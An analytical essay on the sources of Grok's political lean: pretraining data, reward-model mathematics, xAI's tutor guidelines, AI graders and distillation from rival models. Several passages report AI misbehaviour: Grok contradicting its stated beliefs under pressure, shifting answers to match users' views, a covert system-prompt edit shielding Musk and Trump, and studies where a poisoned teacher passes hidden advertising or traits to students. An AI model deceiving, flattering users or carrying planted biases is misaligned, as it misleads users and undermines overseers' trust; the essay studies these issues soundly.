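The evidence suggests that filters don't make a model more left-wing. Dolmino 3 is the smaller, more heavily filtered collection that OLMo 3's developers used for the last tenth of the pretraining computation. Its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is slightly lower than Dolma 3's. The least curated collections, The Pile and RefinedWeb, have the highest ratios. The collections differ in age and sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it doesn't support the idea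 that quality filters select for left-wing text.

The filtered collection also contained much less news. Documents from left-leaning outlets fell from 1.09% of Dolma 3 to 0.10% of Dolmino 3. If xAI's filters work similarly, they would raise the share of textbooks and scientific papers and lower that of newspapers. Grok would then learn the consensus on vaccines more from the scientific literature than from the press.

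By these figures, a developer would need to drop about 44% of the left-leaning documents from Dolma 3, or 61% from The Pile, to leave equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning ones. That is drastic but possible. The imbalance may be much greater on a settled factual question. If 95 of every 100 relevant passages say that vaccines do not cause autism and five say that they do, the developer would have to delete 90 of the 95 to make the two claims equally common. Filtering the data is therefore a more realistic way to reduce political slant than to reduce agreement with experts.

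### Does the lean carry over into the model?

Ceron and colleagues tested whether the models take the same positions as their training data in eight policy areas, including welfare, migration, environmental protection, and law and order. They had an AI model judge whether each document in the data supported or opposed the policy. To find the models' positions, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, including one that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions and collected 30 answers per version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

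The models' stances closely matched those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Both the documents and the models tended to favour more welfare and environmental protection and to oppose restrictions on migration. In nearly all the training sets, the stance on law and order was the weakest, and most models had no strong preference on it either. Ceron and colleagues note that an earlier study of US Supreme Court issues also found a strong correlation between models' positions and their training data.

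This is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.88 suggests. Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy area, and the 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. More seriously, the four pretraining collections correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. Any of the models would probably match any of the collections nearly as well as its own, so the results can't establish that a model got its positions from its particular data. A third factor could also produce the match. If most people who write about childcare want more of it, that preference will appear both in web text and in the ratings people give a chatbot's answers.

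Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) by changing the data. They continued pretraining existing language models on left-wing, centrist or right-wing news and Reddit posts, and gave them the Political Compass Test before and after. The models generally moved towards the politics of the new text, but most shifts were small. So the slant of training text does affect a model's politics, but some additional training on partisan text does little to undo what the model has already learned. The models were tiny by current standards, and none was an assistant.

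### What xAI has disclosed

xAI has said very little about the training text of the versions that Musk complained about most. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that when Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the company said it had learned to predict tokens in "math, coding, and other data" but didn't disclose the datasets.

SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives a longer account of the training data for newer models. The company updated it on 12 August for the release of Grok 4.6 in the European Union. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including scientific text, legal and official documents, posts on X and source code. xAI's web crawler gathered pages from January 2024 to June 2026, including educational, technical, government and "general-interest" sources. The company also bought licences for some text and used conversations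 with Grok, subject to users' privacy settings.

Most of the kinds of text the document names are ones in which experts and officials set out their positions. A model that learned from a great deal of scientific and government text would probably agree with scientists and governments, whatever its developer's politics. The document doesn't mention Wikipedia or any news outlet, but Grok 4.5 may have learned from them too, since "publicly available" web pages could include both. The document also gives no percentages.

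It also says xAI filtered the data for "quality and safety", but doesn't explain what counts as quality. It doesn't indicate whether xAI selected text by political content, as Musk's diagnosis seems to require. xAI also used Grok 4.3 and other models to write some of the training material. Because of the filtering and the model-written text, the frequencies that Grok 4.5 learned are not simply those of the web.

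Posts on X are the one large source of training text that sets Grok apart from its rivals, and they could make its answers less mainstream. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of misinformation and conspiracy theories (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). How much these posts affect Grok's answers depends on their share of the training text, which xAI has not disclosed.

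The replies to Musk's June 2025 call for "divisive facts" show what a deliberate attempt to add B passages might bring in. According to Czopek, they included the false claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. CBS News reports that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies or checked their quality.

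The replies would hardly have mattered in pretraining. If 100,000 people had each sent in 50 tokens, the total would have been 5 million tokens, or one part in two million of a 10-trillion-token dataset. The same replies could have had much more effect as example answers in post-training, where the datasets are far smaller.

### Base models compared with assistants

If web text is the main cause, a base model should already lean the way the finished assistant does. The best-known evidence against this is a 2024 study by Rozado, which tested 24 assistants and a few base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Unlike most of the assistants, the base models scored close to the political centre. On the face of it, the slant came from post-training.

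However, base models are bad at taking tests. They may respond to a questionnaire item by writing another item, or pick an option for reasons unrelated to the content. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale. Suppose a model would score 60 points left of centre if it responded sensibly to every item, but it answers four items in five at random. Its expected score is then only 12 points left of centre. Rozado recognised the problem and treated this part of his results as inconclusive.

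Ceron and colleagues worked around some of this noise by asking for many answers and writing the prompts as text to continue. The signal from base models was still weak. OLMo 3's base model took no statistically significant position in two of the eight policy areas, Falcon 2 in another two, and Pythia in four. But in OLMo 3, the only family the researchers could examine at every stage, the base model leaned the same way as the later assistant versions. Its stances correlated with its pretraining data at about 0.92, and after the first stage of post-training, the correlation with that stage's data was 0.96.

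Correlation is useful here because it ignores the overall size of the scores. If random answers shrink all eight of a base model's stances towards zero by the same proportion, its average looks centrist but the pattern across policies stays the same. This could reconcile the two studies, since Rozado's base models may have had a similar lean to the assistants, obscured by noise that post-training later removed.

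OLMo 3's post-training data contained fewer political documents than its pretraining data, but they leaned much further left. There were 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one among the example answers, and 4.5 among the pairs of better and worse answers. The pretraining ratios were 1.77 and 1.66. The assistant's stronger positions could therefore come from better comprehension of the questions or from slant added in post-training, and the study can't separate the two.

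Pythia does not fit the web-text explanation well. It was trained on The Pile, which has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four datasets, yet it was the only model that slightly favoured restricting migration. The correlation between its positions and its training data was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. It also gave many invalid answers, so its positions may be mostly noise.

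In a newer comparison, the roleplay test by Khetan and Khetan, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen averaged 25.7 and the assistant version 26.1, with positive scores being liberal. If post-training were the main source of slant, the gap would probably be larger. But because the test had only 20 scenarios and the scores varied widely, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the data are compatible with a real gap of up to 8 points in either direction.

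The "base" version may also have been less of a base model than its name suggests, since it played a character through four stages and then reflected on its performance. Many developers now include instructions and example answers in the pretraining data. Ceron and colleagues list FLAN, a well-known collection of such tasks, in the training data of three of the open model families they compared. A modern base model may already have had some of the training that used to separate it from an assistant. That would make it better at political tests but less suitable for isolating the effect of web text.

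Researchers can test the first version of Grok directly, because xAI released the weights of Grok-1's 314-billion-parameter base model in March 2024. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that this was the raw model from the end of pretraining in October 2023, with no fine-tuning for dialogue or anything else. Researchers could compare it with the chatbot that Rozado placed on the libertarian left in December 2023. Neither Ceron and colleagues nor Khetan and Khetan tested the base model. The comparison would still leave some doubt about the cause, because by October 2023 the web already contained text written with ChatGPT.

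Shared web text explains why Grok-1 and ChatGPT were so close together in that first test, but it can't explain why leading models were so far apart in the Washington Post's test of June 2026. If the companies' pretraining collections are as similar to each other as the open ones are, most of that difference must have come from later stages of training. Grok 4.3's differences from its rivals on migration and gender also suggest this, because the open collections lean clearly to the left on those subjects.

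## How post-training and its raters shape political answers

Two companies can train on similar web text and still produce assistants with different politics, because in post-training each company decides which answers are good and trains its model to give more like them. Post-training could therefore be a source of Grok's mainstream answers, and it also gave xAI a powerful way to change them.

### From ratings to answers

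Standard post-training starts with example answers written by annotators. The model trains on these answers with the same loss function as in pretraining and picks up the annotators' habits, such as how often they hedge.

Next, annotators compare answers in pairs. The model writes two answers to the same question, an annotator picks the better one, and the developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The usual way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

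P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A, and a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%. If 60% of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The formula can't represent two camps of raters with opposite values, so it assigns a 60–40 political disagreement the same gap as a small difference in quality that raters often misjudge.

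The last step, reinforcement learning, makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this produces strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average of r − β × average of ln(p/p₀),

where p₀ is an answer's probability before this step and p is its probability now. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, r − β ln(p/p₀) must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting some probability towards an answer with a higher value would increase the total. Solving for p gives the result that matters here:

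p is proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β).

With β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of answer A by about 58. A model that started out giving A and B equally often ends up giving A 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred B.

| Raters who prefer A | Probability of A before | β | Probability of A after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 55% | 50% | 0.1 | 88% |
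| 60% | 20% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |

The model reproduces the split among its raters only in the last row, where the penalty for drifting from the starting model is large. These figures assume a perfect reward model and training that runs to completion. Developers often stop earlier, and xAI's model cards don't give its settings, so 98% is not an estimate for Grok. But when β is small, a mild majority among raters can become an answer the model gives almost every time.

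Ratings can also change a model's answers much more easily than filtering web text can. In the earlier example, where 70 passages in 100 gave answer A and 20 gave B, a developer had to delete more than 50 of the 70 before B overtook A. With ratings and β = 0.1, B would overtake A once slightly more than 53% of raters preferred B. So web text alone doesn't fully explain why Grok stayed mainstream. Either xAI's ratings hardly covered the questions Musk cared about, or its raters and graders mostly accepted the mainstream answers.

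### Whose preferences carry over

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that feedback shifts a model's opinions. The study compared nine models' answers to almost 1,500 Pew Research Center survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier respondents than its base models were. One of the feedback-trained models expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, the kind of uniformity the formula predicts when most raters lean the same way.

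That comparison couldn't isolate the raters' effect, because the models differed in other ways too. But OpenAI's raters were an unusual group. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) described the company's method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They relied on about 40 contractors and acknowledged that this group didn't represent everyone the models would affect.

Ali and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They collected ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then used the ratings to train models. Conservatives rated the responses about 28% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and models trained on different social groups' ratings behaved differently. But the ratings covered qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness, so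 the study doesn't show how far raters' politics would shape a model's position on an issue such as immigration.

Both raters and web text influence a reward model, because developers usually build one by adapting a language model that has already learned from web text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and on Google's Gemma favoured different values even after identical training on the same preference data. Some of what looks like the raters' influence may therefore come from web text, through the reward model's own pretraining.

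The instructions given to raters may matter more than the raters' own politics. CBS News explains that developers write detailed manuals of the stances they want, which human or AI reviewers use to grade answers. A conservative annotator following a manual that favours caution will therefore give cautious answers higher grades. eWeek, summarising the New York Times, reports that researchers partly attribute chatbots' leftward lean to reinforcement methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses. This can happen without anyone intending a political result, because on transgender rights or welfare, the answer that sounds kinder is often the one that readers place on the left.

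Developers can also shape a model's political answers directly. Anthropic trains Claude on written character traits, including even-handedness, and regularly revises them. xAI's attempt with Grok was more controversial.

### What xAI told its tutors

The best account of xAI's instructions is Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, published in February 2025, around the release of Grok 3. It draws on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. In a training document that new tutors had to read, xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Under its ten principles, tutors were to favour answers that were unbiased, sceptical of popular narratives and free of preaching. Grok was to avoid certain subjects, including racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and climate activism, unless a user raised them.

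The document also marked sample answers as good or bad:

| Question | Answer | xAI's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the US government doing about the border crisis? | Listed official measures and called for a humane approach | Violation: it left out critics of the government |
| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes, but the impact may differ because racism is often systemic | Violation: it should have been "a hard yes" |
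| What do you think of Disney's diversity quota? | It could help create meaningful representation | Violation: it gave an opinion while claiming to have none |
| How do you define a black person, and what about the "one-drop rule"? | Defined the term by ancestry and called the rule antiquated | "A shining example of what Grok should be" |
| Would misgendering people or nuclear war do more harm? | Misgendering can be hurtful, but the scale of harm is very different | The proper answer |

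These examples would make Grok sound less progressive, but they would hardly stop it giving mainstream answers. Most experts and newspapers would accept the two approved answers. xAI rejected the other three for what they emphasised, omitted or moralised about, not for any factual claim. A tutor following the document could still have approved Grok's answer that right-wing violence had killed more people, provided Grok didn't preach.

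Tutors were also instructed to reject responses stating that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". That rule would have favoured some answers that annoyed Musk's supporters, such as a flat no to the question of whether vaccines cause autism.

In late 2024 xAI started a separate project on "political neutrality" that went further. Tutors challenged Grok on feminism, socialism and gender identity and adjusted its responses. They watched for terms such as "LGBTQ+" that Grok used unprompted, and taught it to be more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories. That last aim conflicts with expert consensus. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, told Wired the same month that models should adapt to the user and lean slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote".

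Four workers told Business Insider that the training appeared to heavily prioritise right-wing beliefs. One described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought xAI's process filtered out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, described the training as "very normal work". The documents are better evidence than these impressions, but they don't show how many political ratings the tutors produced.

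How often the guidelines decide a comparison could determine which answer Grok usually gives. Suppose annotators left to themselves would prefer mainstream answer A 60% of the time, and the guidelines make them choose B in some fraction of comparisons. Most ratings favor B only if that fraction exceeds one in six. If it is one in ten, A still wins 54% of the time, and a model that began at 50/50 with β = 0.1 gives A in 83% of its answers. Guidelines can therefore change a noticeable number of ratings without changing Grok's usual answer.

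A comment quoted in the LessWrong post *Grok Grok* suggests that Musk simply ordered xAI not to train in any "woke" politics, that the company then used industry-standard methods, and that Grok's views emerged by themselves. The commenter admits having no specific evidence. The documents count against this popular theory because they show that xAI's instructions to tutors were not standard, though its methods may well have been.

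### From tutors to AI graders

xAI has used tutors since the beginning. The Pratt Perspective, in *Grok AI*, quotes the Grok-1 model card as listing material from AI tutors among the training data. By September 2025 there were about 1,500 of them. That month xAI dismissed about 500 and told them it no longer needed most generalists, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). It announced at the same time that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold, in fields such as science, finance, medicine and safety. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) also put the number of layoffs at 500 or more.

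The new recruits had little to do with politics. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes xAI's search for people who understood leveraged loans and distressed debt. In June 2026 xAI paused hiring specialists, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026), which adds that rivals typically rely more on workers from outside firms. Days later an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink service took over the Grok training team, which by then had "hundreds of experts" (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026)).

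Generalists seem the most likely people to have rated everyday political answers, so xAI probably had fewer such human ratings after September 2025. It was also using AI models more as judges. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists three kinds of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards (for example, a correct answer to a maths problem) and grading by models. When xAI launched Grok 4.1 that November, it said it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. It didn't say in that passage whose models they were.

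The switch matters because an AI grader asked to score accuracy will tend to favour what it learned in its own training, which on most factual questions is the mainstream position. Suppose xAI's guidelines lead 55% of human raters to prefer answer B, a reward gap of 0.20, while an AI grader scores A 0.5 higher for accuracy. If training adds the two scores together, the grader outweighs the guidelines and A leads by 0.30. At β = 0.1, a model that began at 50/50 would then give A 95% of the time.

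Training for honesty could have a similar effect. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a judge model lowers Grok's reward for undesirable behavior, including deception. xAI measures deception by checking whether Grok, under pressure, contradicts beliefs it states in a neutral setting. The rate fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20. If Grok learned from web text that vaccines don't cause autism, a penalty for contradicting its own beliefs would make that answer harder to change. xAI suggests that better instruction-following may explain the lower rate, so the size of any effect from honesty training is unknown.

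Ordinary users may supply ratings too, since xAI's privacy policy allows the company to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to improve the service. People often reward agreement, which would push Grok towards the opinions of whoever is asking rather than towards the mainstream. In one of xAI's tests, two versions of a conversation differed only in what the user believed, such as whether aliens are real. Grok 4.20's response changed substantially in 35% of the pairs, compared with 36% for Grok 4.

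#### xAI's only published score for political bias

The Grok 4 card includes a test of what xAI calls "soft bias", which is framing the facts more favourably for one side. Each item is a pair of mirrored questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. A judge model scores each pair of answers 0 for no significant difference in sentiment, 0.5 for some and 1 for a lot. Grok 4 averaged 0.36 on the developer interface, so between 36% and 72% of the pairs showed a difference.

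The score doesn't show which side a model favors, so it can't confirm or refute Musk's complaint that Grok leaned left. It is also a poor training target when the facts differ between the groups being compared. If one group has committed more violence, accurate answers to the two questions should differ in forcefulness. Training a model to optimize this score would make its tone more symmetrical but might make its answers less accurate.

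xAI's main remedy was to add instructions to the system prompt, which it said "sharply reduces" political bias, though it gave no score without them. That it relied on the prompt suggests that post-training had not made Grok 4 as even-handed as xAI wanted. The company published no equivalent score in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) or for Grok 4.20, and the contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) list no political test either.

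#### What remains undisclosed

xAI hasn't said who rates Grok's political answers, what their current instructions are, or how much weight their ratings carry against those of AI graders. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which draws on documents from the time of Grok 3, gives the company zero for disclosing the sources of its human-made data, the instructions behind it, and the pay and location of the workers. It also gives zero for disclosing which models wrote synthetic training data and why.

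xAI has since become slightly more open on that last point. It states that Grok 4.5 wrote example solutions for training Grok 4.6 in science, software and office work, and that other models screened out the bad ones. When one Grok trains the next, a habit can survive after the people who rewarded it have left. Models from rival companies could pass on their habits in the same way if xAI used their answers as examples.

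### The politics of the people who build the models

On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance gave the political version of this explanation in a speech at Samford University in Alabama. "With the possible exception of Elon Musk", he said, the creators of virtually every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that he warned they would embed their worldview in every response. As an example, he said Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

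Musk had offered a milder version in August. Basenor's *What Shapes Grok's Political Alignment?* (2026) quotes his post, which attributed AI bias to the political views of the San Francisco Bay Area and said Grok was more centred because it was "California plus Texas". In 2023 and 2025, he instead blamed text from the internet as a whole.

The journalist Parker Molloy (2026) replied to Vance in The New Republic with *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objecting that the one builder Vance exempted is "the one guy who's been caught doing it". This is a fair criticism of the exemption, but it doesn't refute Vance's general claim, because if Musk can put his politics into a chatbot, other people can too.

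Vance's claim needs a mechanism, however, since engineers don't write a chatbot's answers. They could influence its politics by choosing the data, writing the rubrics or picking the models that grade its answers. Most chatbots lean left, which could result from these choices, but also from shared web text or from raters who reward kindness. The builders' intentions clearly aren't enough to determine a chatbot's politics. In the Washington Post's test, even Gab's avowedly conservative Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers.

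xAI might have imported the industry's habits along with its staff. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* notes that Musk caught up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by hiring engineers from them. Babuschkin, the co-founder who led much of its engineering, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such people would bring methods, code and a sense of what a good answer looks like, and a developer's default rubric might contain political assumptions that nobody on the team had noticed. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped Grok's political answers.

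In the one incident that xAI itself blamed on a rival's culture, an employee had steered Grok away from mainstream answers. In February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3, users discovered that the public chatbot's system prompt told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports Babuschkin's explanation that the change was made without permission by an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

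A progressive who had brought OpenAI's politics to xAI would hardly have shielded Musk and Trump from criticism. The employee may instead have brought a habit of quietly patching answers that embarrass the company, or may just have wanted to please the boss. Babuschkin's account is the only one available, and xAI had an interest in blaming a competitor. Neither this edit nor a later one in May would have moved Grok to the left. In May, xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok on X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

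The February episode provides little evidence about raters, because editing a prompt doesn't retrain the model. But it suggests that Grok's criticism of Musk didn't depend on a particular instruction. When Fortune asked the same questions, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

Musk seems to accept that the people who produce a model's training material shape the model. In August 2026 he told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work and called the employees its "parents", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026).

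### Should xAI's own guidelines have changed the answers?

Grok's record counts against the idea that left-leaning raters were the main cause of its answers. xAI was unusually well placed to remove their influence, because it employed many of its own tutors, warned them in its guidelines about "woke" answers, and may have screened them for their politics. Yet Grok 4, released at least five months after those guidelines were in use, still scored left of centre on Promptfoo's questions, and Americans rated Grok the most left-slanted major model later that summer.

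Grok's mainstream answers are only weak evidence against the idea that post-training shapes a model's politics. xAI's guidelines for the tutors who rate Grok's responses mostly concerned tone and emphasis, so tutors could follow them and still favor responses that stated mainstream facts. AI graders and honesty training may have reinforced those facts. xAI may also have collected too few political ratings to outweigh everything else the model had learned.

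Post-training seems to have eventually moved Grok on some issues. By summer 2026, Grok 4.3 differed from its rivals most on migration, crime and gender, and the tutors' documents and projects had covered the border and gender identity. On climate change, where the documents warned against activism but gave no reason to dispute the science, Grok stayed close to the consensus. It is uncertain whether the guidelines caused the shift, because they predate it by more than a year and xAI changed its data, graders and staff in between. To find out, xAI would have to train the same base model with and without the guidelines and publish both sets of answers.

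## What Grok may have taken from rival models

Elon Musk testified on 30 April 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. He was testifying in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he helped found, of betraying its original nonprofit purpose. An OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had ever "distilled" OpenAI's technology. TechRound, drawing on reports from the New York Times and Reuters, quotes Musk as replying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and as saying that xAI had "partly" done so. He later testified that it was "standard practice" to validate one's own AI with other companies' models.

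Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called Musk's admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then. The admission is good evidence because it embarrassed Musk and helped his opponent. Distillation could also explain why xAI's warnings to its tutors about "woke ideology" had so little effect. OpenAI's models had learned from raters who followed different guidelines, and a model trained on those models' answers could pick up the raters' preferences without any xAI tutor approving them.

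But in his quoted answers, Musk doesn't specify which OpenAI models xAI used, which version of Grok learned from them, how much data was involved, or whether the material covered politics or only subjects such as mathematics and code. In the one other reported case, xAI spent months training its coding models on answers from Anthropic's Claude, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder summarised in June 2026 in *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*. Anthropic cut off xAI's official access in January, but xAI engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary service. xAI may have collected very few of Claude's answers on political subjects such as immigration, since it had no reason to use them to improve a coding model.

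Musk's remark about validation is even vaguer. If xAI only compared Grok's test scores with ChatGPT's, the comparison would not have transferred anything from ChatGPT to Grok. If xAI used a rival's model to grade or filter Grok's training answers, that model's biases could affect Grok even if Grok never trained on the rival's output.

### The refusal that cited OpenAI's policy

Suspicion about OpenAI's influence on Grok began in December 2023, the week the chatbot opened to paying subscribers. The Hindu reported that a user had posted a screenshot in which Grok declined a request because of "OpenAI's use case policy", and that in another screenshot Grok told the user to contact OpenAI's support team. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied on 9 December that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up. He called the problem very rare, promised that future versions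 wouldn't have it, and said xAI had used no OpenAI code. Daily Dot noted that many people were unconvinced.

There was some reason to suspect that Grok's post-training had included example answers from ChatGPT. Language models don't usually repeat stray sentences from their training data, and Grok had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy as though it applied to Grok itself. Example answers in post-training teach that kind of behaviour. But people had been posting whole ChatGPT conversations online for a year, including many refusals, so a model could have learned from web pages alone that a refusal mentioning OpenAI often follows a certain kind of request.

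Another possibility, between deliberate copying and accident, is that an engineer added a public collection of ChatGPT conversations to the example answers without querying OpenAI's models. Researchers have published large collections of these conversations for anyone to train on. The incident makes it very likely that text from OpenAI's models reached Grok-1, but it doesn't establish how.

A year after his promise, Babuschkin was still blaming "biased ChatGPT responses" that xAI had struggled to filter out. That is more consistent with a persistent problem than a rare one, although he may have been talking about different symptoms.

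Accidental contamination would probably affect Grok's tone more than its facts, because chatbot text makes the most difference where chatbots answer differently from people. In the earlier example of a factual question, where 70 of 100 web passages gave mainstream answer A, adding 20 chatbot-written passages that all give A raises its share only from 70% to 75%. On a disputed question of values, where 40 passages favour one side, 40 favour the other and 20 hedge, adding 20 chatbot passages that all hedge raises the share of hedging from 20% to 33%.

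### How distillation works

In distillation, developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. In the original version of the method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The usual loss is the KL divergence, the same measure of distance that limits drift in reinforcement learning:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_T(v) × ln(p_T(v) / p_S(v)),

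where v runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each one. The loss is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

As a simplified example, treat three ways of starting an answer about a disputed policy as single tokens. The teacher hedges with probability 0.90, argues in favour with probability 0.08 and argues against with probability 0.02. The student's probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The loss is then

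0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.20) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.20) = 0.246,

and training reduces it by making the student hedge more.

A company can't normally do this with a competitor's model, because it doesn't have the teacher's full probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, call the full method white-box distillation and contrast it with black-box distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written. A developer can do black-box distillation through any public interface by sending the teacher many prompts, saving the answers and training the student on them with the ordinary pretraining loss.

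Both methods train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. In the example, the student's average penalty on the teacher's sampled openings is 0.621, which is the KL divergence of 0.246 plus 0.375, an amount that depends only on the teacher. The student can therefore lower the penalty only by reducing the KL divergence, which is zero when its probabilities match the teacher's. A sampled answer contains only one opening, whereas the teacher's probabilities cover all of them. The opening against the policy would appear on average once in 50 sampled answers, so a small dataset could easily leave it out.

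### Habits that pass along with the answers

The student can pick up political habits even if none of the prompts are political. If a developer asks a rival's chatbot 100,000 questions about medicine, law and household repairs, many of the answers will set out considerations on both sides, recommend an official body or decline requests that break the rival's rules. The student learns this manner of answering along with the information, and the same weights produce its answers about elections. A student that has learned to cite health agencies on medicine might also lean towards government auditors and established newspapers on politics. Nobody has demonstrated that this carryover to politics happened in Grok.

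The transfer of general habits between models is well established, though. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that a classifier could tell answers from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma apart 96.5% of the time. After they trained the base versions of both models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, they trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Training on ordinary sampled answers was enough to transfer a recognisable style, even between models from different companies.

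A habit can also spread beyond the tasks used for distillation. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a teacher model that had learned to insert advertisements for an organisation called "Gibble". Its student inserted them too, including on tasks it hadn't been distilled on.

#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, then train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

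Hidden transfer of this kind from OpenAI's models to Grok should be weak, because xAI trained its own base models. Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely failed when teacher and student started from different base models. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to bring the rest of its behaviour closer. This connection doesn't hold when the starting weights differ. If political opinions could pass from ChatGPT to Grok in this way, xAI couldn't stop them by removing political text.

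Later work has complicated this result but not overturned it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the number experiment on small open models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

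| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows cover Pythia models, and the last covers pairs of one Pythia and one OLMo model. Transfer between different architectures occurs, but it is rare and usually small. The biggest gain was 18.9 points, compared with 98.9 for identical models.

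Much of the signal in Pythia came from how often each number occurred in the biased teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues replaced those lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. The random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

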